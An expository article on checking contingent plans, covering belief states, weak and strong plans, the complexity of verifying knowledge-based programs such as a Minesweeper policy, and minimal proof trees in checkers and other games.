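# Verifying contingent plans: how to check a plan that branches on what happens

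## Plans that react to what happens, and what it means to check them

In a contingent plan, the next action depends on what the person or machine carrying it out observes along the way. Examples include emergency procedures, strategies for board games, the control software of a driverless car and many of the instructions people give each other. Checking, or verifying, such a plan means finding out before anyone relies on it whether it does what it should in the different ways events may unfold. This is harder than checking a fixed list of steps, because a plan with a modest number of forks can have millions of branches, most of which nobody has written down or imagined.

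The subject draws on safety engineering and on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs for making plans. Machines now produce plans no person would have come up with, and it is an open question whether people can meaningfully review branching plans made by planners more capable than themselves.

### Fixed sequences and plans that branch

A linear plan is a fixed sequence of actions that the agent (the person, robot or program carrying out the plan) performs in order, whatever it observes. Everyday plans are usually more flexible. Pryor and Collins, in *Planning for Contingencies*, give the examples of a driver who plans to take one avenue but has a second in mind in case the first is blocked, and of someone who cranks a lawnmower a couple of times and turns to the spark plug if it doesn't start. Early planning programs could not construct such plans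 because they were built on the assumptions that the planner knows the starting conditions in full, every action has a predictable result, and nothing changes except through the planner's own actions. When all of these assumptions hold, a linear plan has no disadvantage, because the agent has nothing to learn along the way. Otherwise, it can permanently rule out options. For example, someone who trusts a sunny forecast and leaves the umbrella at home cannot use it when it rains.

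Suppose a robot car has to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction where it does not have priority, and the driver of an approaching car may or may not give way. *Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) uses this "unprotected left" to show the drawback of a fixed sequence of actions. The robot does not know what the other driver intends, so no path through the junction at a time fixed in advance is sure to be clear. The best fixed sequence is therefore to wait outside the junction until the other car has passed, then turn. A contingent plan does better. The robot enters the junction, watches whether the other driver yields, and turns or waits accordingly. Entering also signals that the robot wants to turn, which may prompt the other driver to yield. Rhinehart and colleagues tried several such manoeuvres in a driving simulator, where planners limited to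 fixed sequences failed and their contingent planner did well.

The contingent plan is faster, but it takes more checking. For the cautious plan, a reviewer has to check one course of action, in which the car stays out of the way until the road is clear. Under the contingent plan, the car is already inside the junction when it detects what the other driver is doing, so the reviewer has to check that both continuations are safe from there.

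A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may be in. As Rhinehart and colleagues point out, a fixed sequence is a policy whose only input is the time, whereas a contingent plan also takes observations as input. A policy can be written as a tree of branches, a table of situations and actions, or a computer program. Many policies also include a fallback, which is the action to take when no specific branch fits the situation. Instead of following branches written in advance, an agent can replan, which means making a new plan when it observes something unexpected.

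### States, belief states and branches

A state describes everything the model represents about the situation at one moment. In simple models it is a list of facts, each true or false. The world model describes how actions change states, and a reviewer checks the plan against it. The agent often cannot see the whole state. Its belief state is the set of states it considers possible, given what it has done and seen so far. At the junction, the other driver's intention is a hidden part of the state, so the robot's initial belief state contains two states, one in which the driver will yield and one in which the driver will not.

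Brafman and Shani (2014) explain these ideas with a small puzzle in *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*. An agent on a four-by-four grid has to get from the bottom-left corner (1,1) to the top-right corner (4,4) without entering a square that contains a monster, called a "Wumpus". One Wumpus is at 2,3 or 3,2, and a second is at 3,4 or 4,3. The agent cannot see a Wumpus, but it can smell one from any adjacent square, although it cannot tell which adjacent square the smell comes from. Each Wumpus has two possible locations, independent of the other's, so there are four possible states, which make up the initial belief state.

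No linear plan solves the puzzle. The goal square can only be entered from 3,4 or 4,3, and one of these holds a Wumpus, so any fixed route fails in at least half of the four states. A contingent plan can begin by going to 1,3 and smelling. The only neighbour of 1,3 that can hold a Wumpus is 2,3, so a stench means a Wumpus is there, and clean air means it is at 3,2. Either way, the belief state shrinks from four states to two. The agent then passes through whichever of 2,3 and 3,2 is free, smells again at 2,4 or 4,2, and learns which entrance to the goal is open.

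The rule behind this reasoning is short. If *b* is the belief state, and the agent performs action *a* and observes *o*, then the new belief state is

*b*′ = { *a*(*s*) : *s* is in *b*, and performing *a* in *s* gives the observation *o* }

where *a*(*s*) is the state that *a* leads to from *s*. In words, the agent discards the states that would have given a different observation and moves the remaining ones forward.

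Brafman and Shani define a contingent plan as a tree with actions at its nodes and observations on its edges. A branch is one path through the tree, showing what happens given a particular series of observations. The plan for the Wumpus puzzle has four branches, one for each initial state, and it is a solution because the agent reaches the goal at the end of all four.

### Counting the branches

Checking a linear plan from a known starting point is simple. As *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) describes it, the checker tracks every fact, checks that each action's preconditions (the facts that must hold before the agent can perform it) are true when the action is due, and confirms that the goal holds at the end. A 20-step plan needs 20 precondition checks and one goal check.

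If the agent makes a yes/no observation at each of the 20 steps, and every answer affects what it does later, the number of branches doubles at each step and reaches 2^20 = 1,048,576. A reviewer who spent one minute on each branch would need about two years of nonstop work. Brafman and Shani note that plan trees can grow exponentially with the number of facts in the problem, which makes building a complete tree infeasible even for moderately complex problems. Their own planner chooses an action, observes and reconsiders, without ever building a complete tree.

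The same behaviour can often be written much more compactly as a table. If the right action depends on only five yes/no facts, a table of 2^5 = 32 states covers every situation, however long the agent runs and in whatever order it learns the facts. At a minute per row, a reviewer can read the table in about half an hour. The million branches still exist, but each one uses only those 32 rows. This check works only if the five facts also determine whether each action is safe and what it leads to. If whether a bridge will hold depends on a sixth fact that isn't in the table, the row that sends the agent across the bridge can look right and be wrong. The reviewer therefore has to check the choice of facts as well as the rows.

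Some planners compute which facts matter. Muise, McIlraith and Beck describe one, PRP, in *Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance*. PRP works backwards from the goal and at each step keeps only the facts that the rest of the plan needs. To measure the benefit, they took a set of block-stacking problems and added one to five irrelevant variables that every action switched on or off at random. Five such variables multiply the possible outcomes of an action by up to 32. A version of PRP that recorded complete states solved 85 of 150 problems. The version that recorded only relevant facts solved 130, and could not read in the other 20 because they were too big. At the upper end, the two versions' policies differed in size by several orders of magnitude.

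Repeated observations need not add branches either. *Path-Tree Optimization in Discrete Partially Observable Environments using Rapidly-Exploring Belief-Space Graphs* (2022) describes a robot navigating through doors that may be open or shut. Once the robot has seen a door, looking again doesn't change its belief state, so the plan doesn't branch. Twenty looks at five doors therefore give at most 32 branches. This assumes the sensor never errs. If it can err, each further look can change the belief state and add branches.

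How hard a plan is to check therefore depends heavily on how it is written. Results from complexity theory show that a compact plan can still be hard to check, but counting branches alone can make a manageable plan seem infeasible to check.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

In the Wumpus puzzle only the starting state is uncertain. In many problems the actions themselves can turn out in more than one way: a gripper drops its load, or a road is closed. "The plan works" can then mean several things. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, characterised three of them formally, and *PRP Rebooted* (2023) still uses the same distinctions twenty years later:

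- A weak plan reaches the goal on at least one branch.
- A strong plan reaches the goal on every branch.
- A strong cyclic plan reaches the goal on every branch, provided that retries eventually succeed.

*Planning Based on Model Checking* (Nau, 2012) gives the example of a robot that must get from location 1 to location 4. One route goes through 2 and 3, but the move from 2 to 3 sometimes lands the robot at 5 instead. A policy with actions only for locations 1, 2 and 3 is weak, because it has no action for a robot that ends up at 5. Adding the action "from 5, move to 4" makes the policy strong. A direct road also runs from 1 to 4, and a move along it either succeeds or leaves the robot at 1. A policy of trying that road until the move succeeds is strong cyclic.

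Nau's method for finding strong plans works backwards from the goal, which shows how a guarantee can cover every branch without tracing any branch from start to finish. It starts by marking the goal, location 4, as solved. Locations 3 and 5 are solved next, since each has a move that leads only to 4. Location 2 is then solved because its move can lead only to 3 or 5. Finally, location 1 is solved by its move to 2, which completes the proof.

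A reviewer who reads through a plan assuming that each action goes as intended has confirmed only that the plan is weak, meaning that it can reach the goal. A standard test problem that Muise and colleagues use shows how inadequate this check can be. A car has to cross a triangular network of roads, where any drive may end in a flat tyre and only some stops have a spare. The direct road looks best if nothing goes wrong, but a flat tyre at a stop without a spare ends the journey. The long way round, by the far corner of the triangle, has a spare at every stop. The problem was hard for planners partly because the direct road is so attractive.

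Strong cyclic plans suit tasks where failure is common but does little harm. Nebel and Mattmüller (2014), in *AI Planning*, mention hitting a coconut, where a blow may have no effect, and building a house of cards, where a slip takes the builder further from the goal. Such a plan may run for any number of steps, but the goal stays within reach from every state the agent can get into. Near-certain success also requires a fairness assumption, which is that each possible outcome of an action has some chance of happening every time the agent tries it. If each blow cracks the coconut with probability *p*, independently of earlier blows, then *n* blows all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.2 and 20 blows, this is about 1%.

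Fairness is an assumption about the world that can be false. For example, a key that does not fit a lock on the first try will not fit on the hundredth, because every attempt fails for the same reason. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes strong plans as winning strategies against an adversary, and strong cyclic plans as winning strategies against nature. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) makes the same distinction by labelling actions "adversarial" or "fair", which at least lets a reviewer see and dispute the assumption.

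Even within the model, a planner's results are not always correct. When Muise and colleagues compared PRP with an earlier planner, FIP, the version of FIP they used reported strong cyclic plans for 11 problems that have none.

### How a plan differs from a proof

Under the three definitions, a plan either holds or does not, somewhat like a theorem. A proof lays out all its steps, so a reader who has found each one sound has checked the whole. A proof can also branch. For example, to show that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*, we can write it as *n*(*n* + 1) and take two cases. If *n* is even, the first factor is even; if *n* is odd, the second one is, and logic guarantees that there are no other cases.

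*Conformant Graphplan* (Smith and Weld, 1998) describes a type of planning very close to this. A conformant plan is a linear plan that works in every state the world might be in, without any observations. Checking it involves what Smith and Weld call "case analysis". In their example, an old puzzle, one of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking the right package in a toilet disarms it. The plan to dunk both is valid because it works if the bomb is in package 1 and also if it is in package 2.

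Smith and Weld then add that each dunk clogs the toilet and makes it unusable. Each case alone still has an easy solution, but no fixed sequence of actions now covers both, because dunking one package rules out dunking the other. The arguments for different cases in a proof never interfere with each other, but an agent that doesn't know which case it is in must deal with the side effects of actions it takes for the other cases.

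A larger difference is that a plan's list of cases depends on facts about the world, so whether the list is complete is an empirical question. The puzzle's author stipulated that the bomb is in one of the two packages. If it were in a third, the plan would fail even though the case analysis was flawless. Pryor and Collins acknowledge that their planning program, Cassandra, relies on the assumption that it is given every source of uncertainty and every possible outcome of each. It also makes no allowance for outside events while the plan runs. In one of their examples, a faulty drinks machine either delivers a can or does not. Cassandra would have no branch for a machine that delivers the wrong drink. *Tycho* (2026), which presents a system that learns how a game behaves by playing it, describes the same limit. A route that passes the system's check is consistent with the learned model, but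 it may still be wrong about moves the system has never observed.

A plan can have a branch for every case and still prescribe the wrong action in some of them. "The other driver yields, or the other driver does not yield" leaves nothing out, and a fallback does the same for a plan of any size. But "does not yield" includes a driver who keeps going, a driver who brakes and then changes their mind, and a driver who stops dead in the middle of the junction, and the plan's only action for all of them is to wait. Whether waiting is right in every such case is again a question about traffic, and the reviewer has to answer it without a list of the cases.

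Nuclear safety analysts debated decades ago whether a list of scenarios can be complete. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines a risk as a set of triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*): a scenario, its probability and the damage it does. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of 1975, had objected that the real list of scenarios is infinite, and they worried about the ones the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this point but add that it counts equally against any alternative to building reactors. They propose adding a scenario called "other" and judging its probability from evidence, as with any other scenario. Part of the evidence is that nothing in this category has happened yet, because anything that had would already be listed separately.

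Bayes' theorem shows how much weight to give that evidence. On the usual model of random events, *T* years without a surprise multiply the credibility of a yearly rate *φ* by e^(−*φT*), before rescaling. After 1,000 reactor-years without a surprise, the credibility of a rate of one per century falls by a factor of about 22,000, while a rate of one per 10,000 years keeps about 90% of its credibility. A clean record is thus strong evidence against frequent surprises but almost no evidence about rare ones, which are the ones people fear in a reactor. In a later talk, Garrick still named incompleteness as the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

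Proofs and plans also differ in how much an error matters. A single false step invalidates a proof, even if the theorem is true, but a plan with a bad branch can still be good, like a route to work that fails if a bridge collapses. How much the bad branch matters depends on how likely it is and how much harm it does. A plan that fails on one branch in a million may be much better than one that fails on half of them, although both count only as weak plans.

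Kaplan and Garrick describe risk by a curve that shows how probable each level of damage is, and Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise describes it by the probability distribution of outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick consider it misleading to multiply probability by harm and compare the results, because this equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. For example, one chance in a million of a million deaths gives the same product as one certain death. A reviewer who judges a plan by its risk can leave some branches unexamined, unlike the reader of a proof. But the reviewer needs some reason to believe that those branches are rare or harmless, which is hard to establish without examining them.

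### Ways to check a plan

Any check needs a specification, the written conditions every branch must satisfy. A counterexample is a branch or state in which the plan violates at least one of these conditions. There are broadly three ways to look for a counterexample or show that none exists.

The most direct way to check a contingent plan is to test every branch, or every state the plan can reach, against the specification. *VeriPlan* (2025) does this for everyday plans written by a language model. It uses a model checker, a program that examines each state of the plan and lists the rules the plan breaks.

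Another approach is to prove an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so one proof covers every branch. In the Wumpus puzzle, if a plan moves the agent only onto squares that are free in every state of the current belief state, then "the agent is on a square that it knows to be free" is an invariant. This shows that the agent stays safe on a grid of any size.

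The last approach is to run the plan on a sample of branches, usually in simulation, and judge the rest from the results. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues review methods of this kind for systems too complex for formal proof. Some search for conditions that make the system fail, and others estimate the probability of failure.

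## A short Minesweeper program that is hard to verify

A plan can be short enough to memorise and still take an enormous amount of work to check. Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains*, study plans of this kind. Their running example is Minesweeper, a computer game in which some squares of a board hide mines and the player has to click all the others. A click on a mine loses the game. A click on any other square reveals how many of the squares around it, diagonals included, hold mines. Their plan for the game comes to three lines:

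```
while you do not know that the board is finished:
    for each square, in order:
        if you know that it holds no mine, click it
```

This is a knowledge-based program, a plan whose conditions refer to what the agent knows. In an ordinary contingent plan, the conditions refer to observations, such as "the square shows a 2". The agent knows that a square is safe if the square has no mine in any state of the agent's current belief state. Knowledge-based programs come from research on distributed computing, and Zanuttini and colleagues ask how well such programs serve as plans.

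### The program and the policy it unfolds into

The example board has four rows and three columns, and squares are written as row, column. The player knows there are two mines and starts with a 1 showing on square 2,2 and a 2 on square 3,2. The 2 means both mines touch 3,2. No square in the top row does, so the top row is safe. The 1 means exactly one mine is at 2,1, 2,3, 3,1 or 3,3, so the other is in the bottom row. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 possible layouts.

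In the run that Zanuttini and colleagues describe, the agent clicks the top row and sees 1, 1 and 0. The 1 in the corner can only come from a mine at (2,1), so (2,3), (3,1) and (3,3) are safe. The agent clicks them and sees 0, 1 and 1. The mine at (2,1) already explains the 1 at (3,1), so (4,1) and (4,2) are safe and the last mine is at (4,3). The agent clicks the two safe squares and stops.

This is one branch. To get the whole policy, one can work out in advance what the agent would know after each possible number, and replace every "if you know" by a test on the number just revealed. Leaving out clicks on squares that are already open, the result is:

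- Click 1,1. If it shows 1, click 1,2, 1,3, 2,3 and 3,1.
  - If 3,1 shows 1, click 3,3, 4,1 and 4,2.
  - If 3,1 shows 2, click 3,3. If that shows 0, click 4,2 and 4,3; if 1, click 4,1 and 4,3.
- If 1,1 shows 0, click 1,2. If that shows 1, click 1,3, 2,1 and 3,1.
  - If 3,1 shows 0, click 3,3, 4,1 and 4,2.
  - If 3,1 shows 1, click 3,3. If that shows 1, click 4,2 and 4,3; if 2, click 4,1 and 4,3.
- If 1,1 and 1,2 both show 0, click 1,3 and 2,1. If 2,1 shows 1, click 2,3 and 3,3.
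  - If 3,3 shows 0, click 4,2 and 4,3.
  - If 3,3 shows 1, click 4,1. If that shows 1, click 4,2; if 2, click 4,3.
- If 1,1, 1,2 and 2,1 all show 0, click 2,3 and 3,1.
  - If 3,1 shows 0, click 4,1 and 4,2.
  - If 3,1 shows 1, click 4,3. If that shows 1, click 4,2; if 2, click 4,1.

There are twelve endings, one for each layout, and a patient reader can confirm that the agent wins in all of them. But the list works only for this board with these two opening numbers, whereas the three-line program can run on any board.

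The list also leaves out the reasons for its steps. An example from Lang and Zanuttini's *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (2013) shows this more clearly. A machine has three components. For each in turn, the program tests the component if the agent doesn't know whether it works, then repairs it if the agent knows it is broken. Suppose the agent knows at the start that components 2 and 3 are not both working, and that component 1 works only if both of them do. The unfolded plan begins by repairing component 1 without a test. It then tests component 2 and, if that one works, repairs component 3 without a test. Both repairs are correct because the background knowledge implies that the components are broken, but someone who reads only the unfolded plan might well think they are mistakes.

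### Five things to want from a policy

Zanuttini and colleagues list five requirements for a good way of writing policies:

- People should be able to understand the policy, so that someone can justify the agent's decisions after a failure, for instance in court.
- It should be concise. Their example is a tiny robot travelling through a human body, with very little room to store a plan.
- It should be generic, which means that one text serves a whole family of problems.
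- It should be verifiable by a reasonably efficient algorithm.
- It should be reactive, meaning that the agent can work out its next action quickly.

No way of writing policies can meet all five, because conciseness conflicts with speed. At one extreme, the agent could carry only the statement of the problem and plan afresh before every move. No policy is shorter, but each move requires solving a full planning problem. A tree like the one above is the other extreme. The agent only has to look up the last number, but the tree can be astronomically large. A knowledge-based program lies in between. Before each action, the agent has to answer questions like "is this true in every state I consider possible?" These are hard in general, although Zanuttini and colleagues point out that modern solvers often answer them fast. An agent can also unfold the program before it starts, perhaps only for the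 next stretch.

Zanuttini and colleagues recommend knowledge-based programs as a way to meet every requirement except speed. This seems too generous about verification, since they themselves found that loop-free programs are harder to check than written-out policies, and that programs with loops are much harder still.

### Why some short programs have no fast equivalent

To prove the conflict is real, Zanuttini and colleagues construct a planning problem around 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. In the planning problem, the formula is hidden, but the agent can ask whether it contains a particular clause, one clause at a time. The agent can also set the variables, and must end by declaring the formula satisfiable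 or unsatisfiable. "Satisfiable" counts as correct only if the agent has set the variables so that the formula is true. "Unsatisfiable" counts as an error if the variables' original values, which the agent never sees, made the formula true, so the agent can safely give that answer only when no values would work. A deadline leaves just enough time to ask about every clause, set each variable once and declare the answer.

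A short knowledge-based program solves this. It asks about every possible clause. If the formula might be satisfiable, it goes through the variables in order, sets each to true if the formula can still be true that way and to false otherwise, and then declares "satisfiable". If the formula cannot be satisfied, it declares "unsatisfiable". The program's length is polynomial in the number *n* of variables, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

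Suppose that for every *n* there were also a reactive policy of polynomial size. We could then solve 3-SAT quickly by running the policy on a formula and noting which declaration it leads to. The policy depends on the number of variables but not on the particular formula, so it would work like a crib sheet for every formula of a given size. P/poly is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time with such a sheet, provided the sheet has polynomial size. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that can be checked quickly, and 3-SAT is among the hardest problems in it. The theorem is therefore that some short knowledge-based programs have no reactive equivalent of polynomial size, unless NP is contained in P/poly.

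The argument depends on the deadline, because without it a short reactive policy could try one assignment after another, using exponentially many actions. The result holds without any unproved assumption for tables that list belief states one by one, because different formulas lead to different belief states, and ten variables give 960 possible clauses and so 2^960 possible formulas. Minesweeper is much like the constructed problem, because deciding whether a board has a safe square to click is also a hard problem of this kind.

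Nobody has proved the assumption used here, that NP is not contained in P/poly. A proof would also show that P and NP differ, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) notes that the P versus NP question was still open on 3 December 2026. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%. His confidence in the assumption can be no higher, because it is the stronger claim.

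Even if the assumption is true, the theorem rules out only polynomial size, and a policy can be larger than polynomial but smaller than exponential. This gap became more important in October 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), 3-SAT can be solved in time whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. Proving that a problem is as hard as 3-SAT is therefore no longer a reason to expect it to take fully exponential time.

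### Refuting a plan with one failing run

Verifying a program here means showing that it is a strong plan, one that reaches the goal on every branch. One failing run is enough to refute a loop-free plan. The run is no longer than the plan, and if the plan is written out like the list above, anyone can replay the run by starting in the given state, looking up each observation, taking the branch it leads to, and checking whether the goal holds at the end. Problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs form the class coNP. Checking a written-out loop-free policy is therefore in coNP, as Lang and Zanuttini observe in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, a 2012 paper that shares its main title with the one on repairs.

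Finding the failing run can be hard even when the plan has no steps. An empty plan works if every possible starting state already satisfies the goal. If the starting states are described by a complicated formula, deciding this is as hard as any problem in coNP. The plan has only one branch, so the difficulty comes from the number of possible starting states.

A failing run of a knowledge-based program takes more work to replay. Suppose a critic, who may pick any branch, claims that on a certain board the agent never clicks square 4,2. Checking the claim requires working out whether the agent would know that 4,2 is safe. The critic can prove that it would not by drawing one layout that fits all the numbers seen so far and has a mine at 4,2. Proving that it would know requires showing that no such layout exists, and there may be no short proof of that. The algorithm in the 2012 paper therefore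 uses a solver for NP problems. Each time the agent senses something, the algorithm guesses an observation and uses the solver to check whether it is possible. At each condition, it uses the solver again to find out which way the agent would go. At the end, it checks whether the goal has failed.

Problems that can be refuted with a short guess plus calls to such a solver form the class Π₂ᴾ, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A typical question in this class has the form "for every *x*, is there a *y* such that …?" Verifying loop-free knowledge-based programs is complete for Π₂ᴾ, meaning it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. Zanuttini and colleagues prove the hardness with a simple program. The agent reads the values of some variables *x*, then presses a button if, as far as it knows, a formula about *x* and some unseen variables *y* could be true. The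 goal is to have pressed the button. The program achieves this exactly when, for every *x*, some *y* makes the formula true, so anyone who could verify such programs quickly could also quickly answer every question of that form.

The extra difficulty disappears when belief tracking, the task of working out what the agent knows, is easy. It tends to be easy when few of the facts in the problem interact. If belief tracking takes polynomial time, anyone can replay a failing run quickly, so verification drops to coNP, the same class as for written-out policies.

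A single failing run proves a loop-free plan wrong, but a correct plan may have no comparably short proof that it works unless NP and coNP are the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

### What loops add

If a program has loops, a failing run may be too long to write down. A model with *n* yes/no facts has 2^*n* states and 2^(2^*n*) − 1 belief states, since every non-empty set of states is a belief state. Lang and Zanuttini construct a short program that passes through every belief state exactly once. It contains no sensing actions, so it has a single branch. It counts by changing what the agent knows. An action with an uncertain result adds a state to the belief state, and another action removes one.

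For *n* = 6, the version in the 2020 paper uses 25 facts, six for counting and 19 for bookkeeping. It goes through about 1.8 × 10^19 belief states, which would take almost 600 years at a billion per second. An ordinary program with 25 yes/no facts and 1,000 lines can run for at most about 34 billion steps, or roughly half a minute at the same speed, before it must stop or risk never stopping. This is because a program that returns to the same line with all its facts unchanged can repeat itself for ever.

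Verifying knowledge-based programs with loops is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with an amount of memory exponential in the size of the input. The checking algorithm follows a possible run step by step, keeping only the current state, the current belief state and a step counter, which shows when the run must have started to repeat. With 50 facts, the belief state alone can take about 140 terabytes, at one bit per possible state.

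This result is also more certain than the loop-free one. If P turned out to equal NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse and loop-free programs could be checked in polynomial time. Checking programs with loops would still take more than polynomial time, because some problems in EXPSPACE provably have no polynomial-time solution.

### Checking a plan and finding one

Checking a linear plan takes only one simulation if the agent knows the starting state and every action has a predictable result. Finding such a plan is much harder. According to Rintanen's *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004), deciding whether one exists is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

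Rintanen shows that finding a plan gets harder as these assumptions are dropped. If actions have uncertain results but the agent can see everything, the plan has to branch, and the problem is EXPTIME-complete (exponential time). If the agent can see nothing, the planner has to reason about belief states, and the problem is EXPSPACE-complete. Contingent planning with partial observation combines the two difficulties and is 2-EXPTIME-complete, where the time allowed is 2 to a power that is itself exponential in the size of the problem.

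| Kind of plan | Deciding whether one exists | Checking a given one |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with known start and predictable actions | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial time, by simulation |
| Contingent, written out, no loops | 2-EXPTIME-complete | In coNP |
| Knowledge-based, no loops | 2-EXPTIME-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete; in coNP if belief tracking is easy |
| Knowledge-based, with loops | 2-EXPTIME-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |

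For the contingent plans in the table, checking a plan is in a lower complexity class than finding one, which is mildly encouraging for a reviewer who could not have produced the plan. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the difficulty of checking is measured against the combined size of the problem and the plan, and the plan may be enormous. The gap narrows if the plan must be short. Lang and Zanuttini show that, with loops, deciding whether a knowledge-based program exists within a given size limit is EXPSPACE-complete, as is checking one. Without loops, deciding existence is one level above checking in the polynomial hierarchy.

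### What the worst case means in practice

All these results describe how the work of checking grows with size in the hardest cases, so a particular plan may still be easy to check. Verifying the Minesweeper program on the four-by-three board is an instance of a hard problem, but a person can do it by hand in a few minutes because there are only twelve layouts. Under the assumptions above, the results rule out a general checker that is fast on every plan. It helps a reviewer to know whether a plan belongs to an easy class, which the plan's writer can partly control.

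One option is to leave out loops or put a modest limit on the length of every run, so that a short failing run can again serve as a refutation. Another is to simplify the account of what the agent knows. *Proof System for Plan Verification under 0-Approximation Semantics* (2011) uses an approximation that records for each fact only whether the agent knows it to be true, knows it to be false or doesn't know. This makes checking easier, and the paper's proof rules build longer verified plans out of shorter ones. But such a record can't express "there is a mine at 4,1, 4,2 or 4,3", so a checker that relies on it can reject plans that work. A third option is to unfold the program and check its branches, which is easier but makes the plan longer.

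The complexity classes also measure how an algorithm's work grows with the size of the problem, not how much effort a person needs to read one page. Zanuttini and colleagues believe their programs are easier to read than written-out policies, but they concede that this cannot be formally proved, and measuring readability takes other methods.

The last line of the Minesweeper program shows that the agent clicks only squares it knows to be safe. As in the Wumpus puzzle, this invariant ensures safety, so the agent never hits a mine as long as the numbers are accurate and it reasons correctly. However, the text does not show whether the agent will finish. If the example board had no opening numbers, the agent would not know any square to be safe, and the program would loop forever without clicking. To find out which boards the program can finish, someone has to work through the layouts.

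## Checkers and Go: strategies tested against every reply, and strategies that were not

A Minesweeper board stays the same while the agent uncovers it. Nothing is hidden in checkers or Go, but an opponent chooses every reply and will pick the most damaging one they can find. A strategy for such a game is a contingent plan whose observations are the opponent's moves. A strategy that never loses, whatever the opponent does, is a strong plan for the goal of at least drawing. The rules also give a complete and exact world model, so these games can test the checking itself without errors from the model.

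### Every reply, but only one move of one's own

Suppose each player always has *b* legal moves and a game lasts *d* moves, counting both sides. There are then *b*^*d* possible games. Checking one strategy requires covering only about *b*^(*d*/2) of them, because the strategy fixes one side's moves and the check branches only when the opponent moves. With ten legal moves per turn and six moves in all, that is 1,000 games instead of 1,000,000.

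Such a check proves a guarantee for one side, for example that the first player can at least draw. Proving the exact result of the game takes a strategy for each side, one showing that the first player can do this well and one showing that the second player can prevent anything better. The first player makes ⌈*d*/2⌉ of the moves (half of *d*, rounded up) and the second makes ⌊*d*/2⌋ (rounded down). Checking the first player's strategy therefore takes *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ games, and checking the second player's takes *b*^⌈*d*/2⌉. The two strategies have one game in common, the one in which they play each other, so the smallest possible proof tree ends in

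*b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1

final positions. Knuth and Moore published this formula in 1975, and the Chessprogramming wiki credits Levin with pointing it out in 1961. For *b* = 10 and *d* = 5 it gives 1,000 + 100 − 1 = 1,099. The table below uses the average numbers of choices that Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, give for three games.

| Game | Choices per turn | All games of six moves | Checking one strategy | Smallest proof tree |
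|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 3 | 729 | 27 | 53 |
| Othello | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,999 |
| Chess | 35 | about 1.8 billion | 42,875 | 85,749 |

Alpha-beta search, the standard algorithm for such games, skips lines that cannot affect the result. It reaches this minimum if it always tries the best move first. A program cannot do that without already knowing the best move, but good programs come close. Plaat and colleagues found that in three tournament programs, the first move tried at deeply searched positions was enough to cut the search short over 90% of the time.

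The formula gives how much work a check takes when someone else supplies the right moves. A reviewer can check the plan of a much stronger planner this way, because the reviewer only has to see what follows from each reply, without understanding why a move is good. But even with the exponent halved, the work grows exponentially with the length of the game.

Merging identical positions saves more work, just as a table can be smaller than a tree. In chess and checkers, the same moves in a different order often lead to the same position. Plaat and colleagues found that recognising these repeats shrank the minimal tree by a factor of 4 in chess at a depth of nine moves, and by a factor of 9 in checkers at a depth of fifteen.

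### The checkers proof

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The work began in 1989 with Chinook, a program built to challenge the world champion, and used more than 200 processors at its peak.

The team worked from both ends of the game. Starting from the end, they computed the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, using the earlier results each time. Nau's method for finding strong plans uses the same idea. The finished database records whether each of 39 trillion positions is a win, loss or draw, and takes up 237 gigabytes. The part for up to eight pieces took seven years to compute, from 1989 to 1996, but only a month when the team repeated the work in 2001.

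A manager program kept the proof tree, which began at the start of the game, and chose which positions to examine next. It sent them to solver programs, which searched ahead until they could prove a value, often by reaching the database. Checkers players must capture when they can, so the number of pieces soon falls to ten, which is few enough for the database to cover.

The proof needs only 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings. Black moves first and has seven possible moves. To show that Black can draw, the proof uses one of them, from square 9 to square 13, and examines all seven White replies. To show that Black cannot do better, it examines the other six opening moves, but needs only one good White reply to each. Five of these replies force Black to make a particular capture. The sixth leaves Black seven choices, all of which the proof has to cover. The total is 7 + 5 +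 7 = 19 openings.

The stored proof tree has about 10 million positions. For each one, the solver searched about 10 million more, and it repeats that search when a user asks for it. The full search from the start of the game therefore covered about 10^14 positions. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that alpha-beta search without the database would have needed about 10^21, even under very favourable assumptions. After completing the proof, they removed the positions it did not need, which left 3.3 million of the 15.1 million that had gone to the solvers for the 19 openings. Most of the effort had gone into finding the proof, which matches the gap in complexity theory between finding a proof and checking one.

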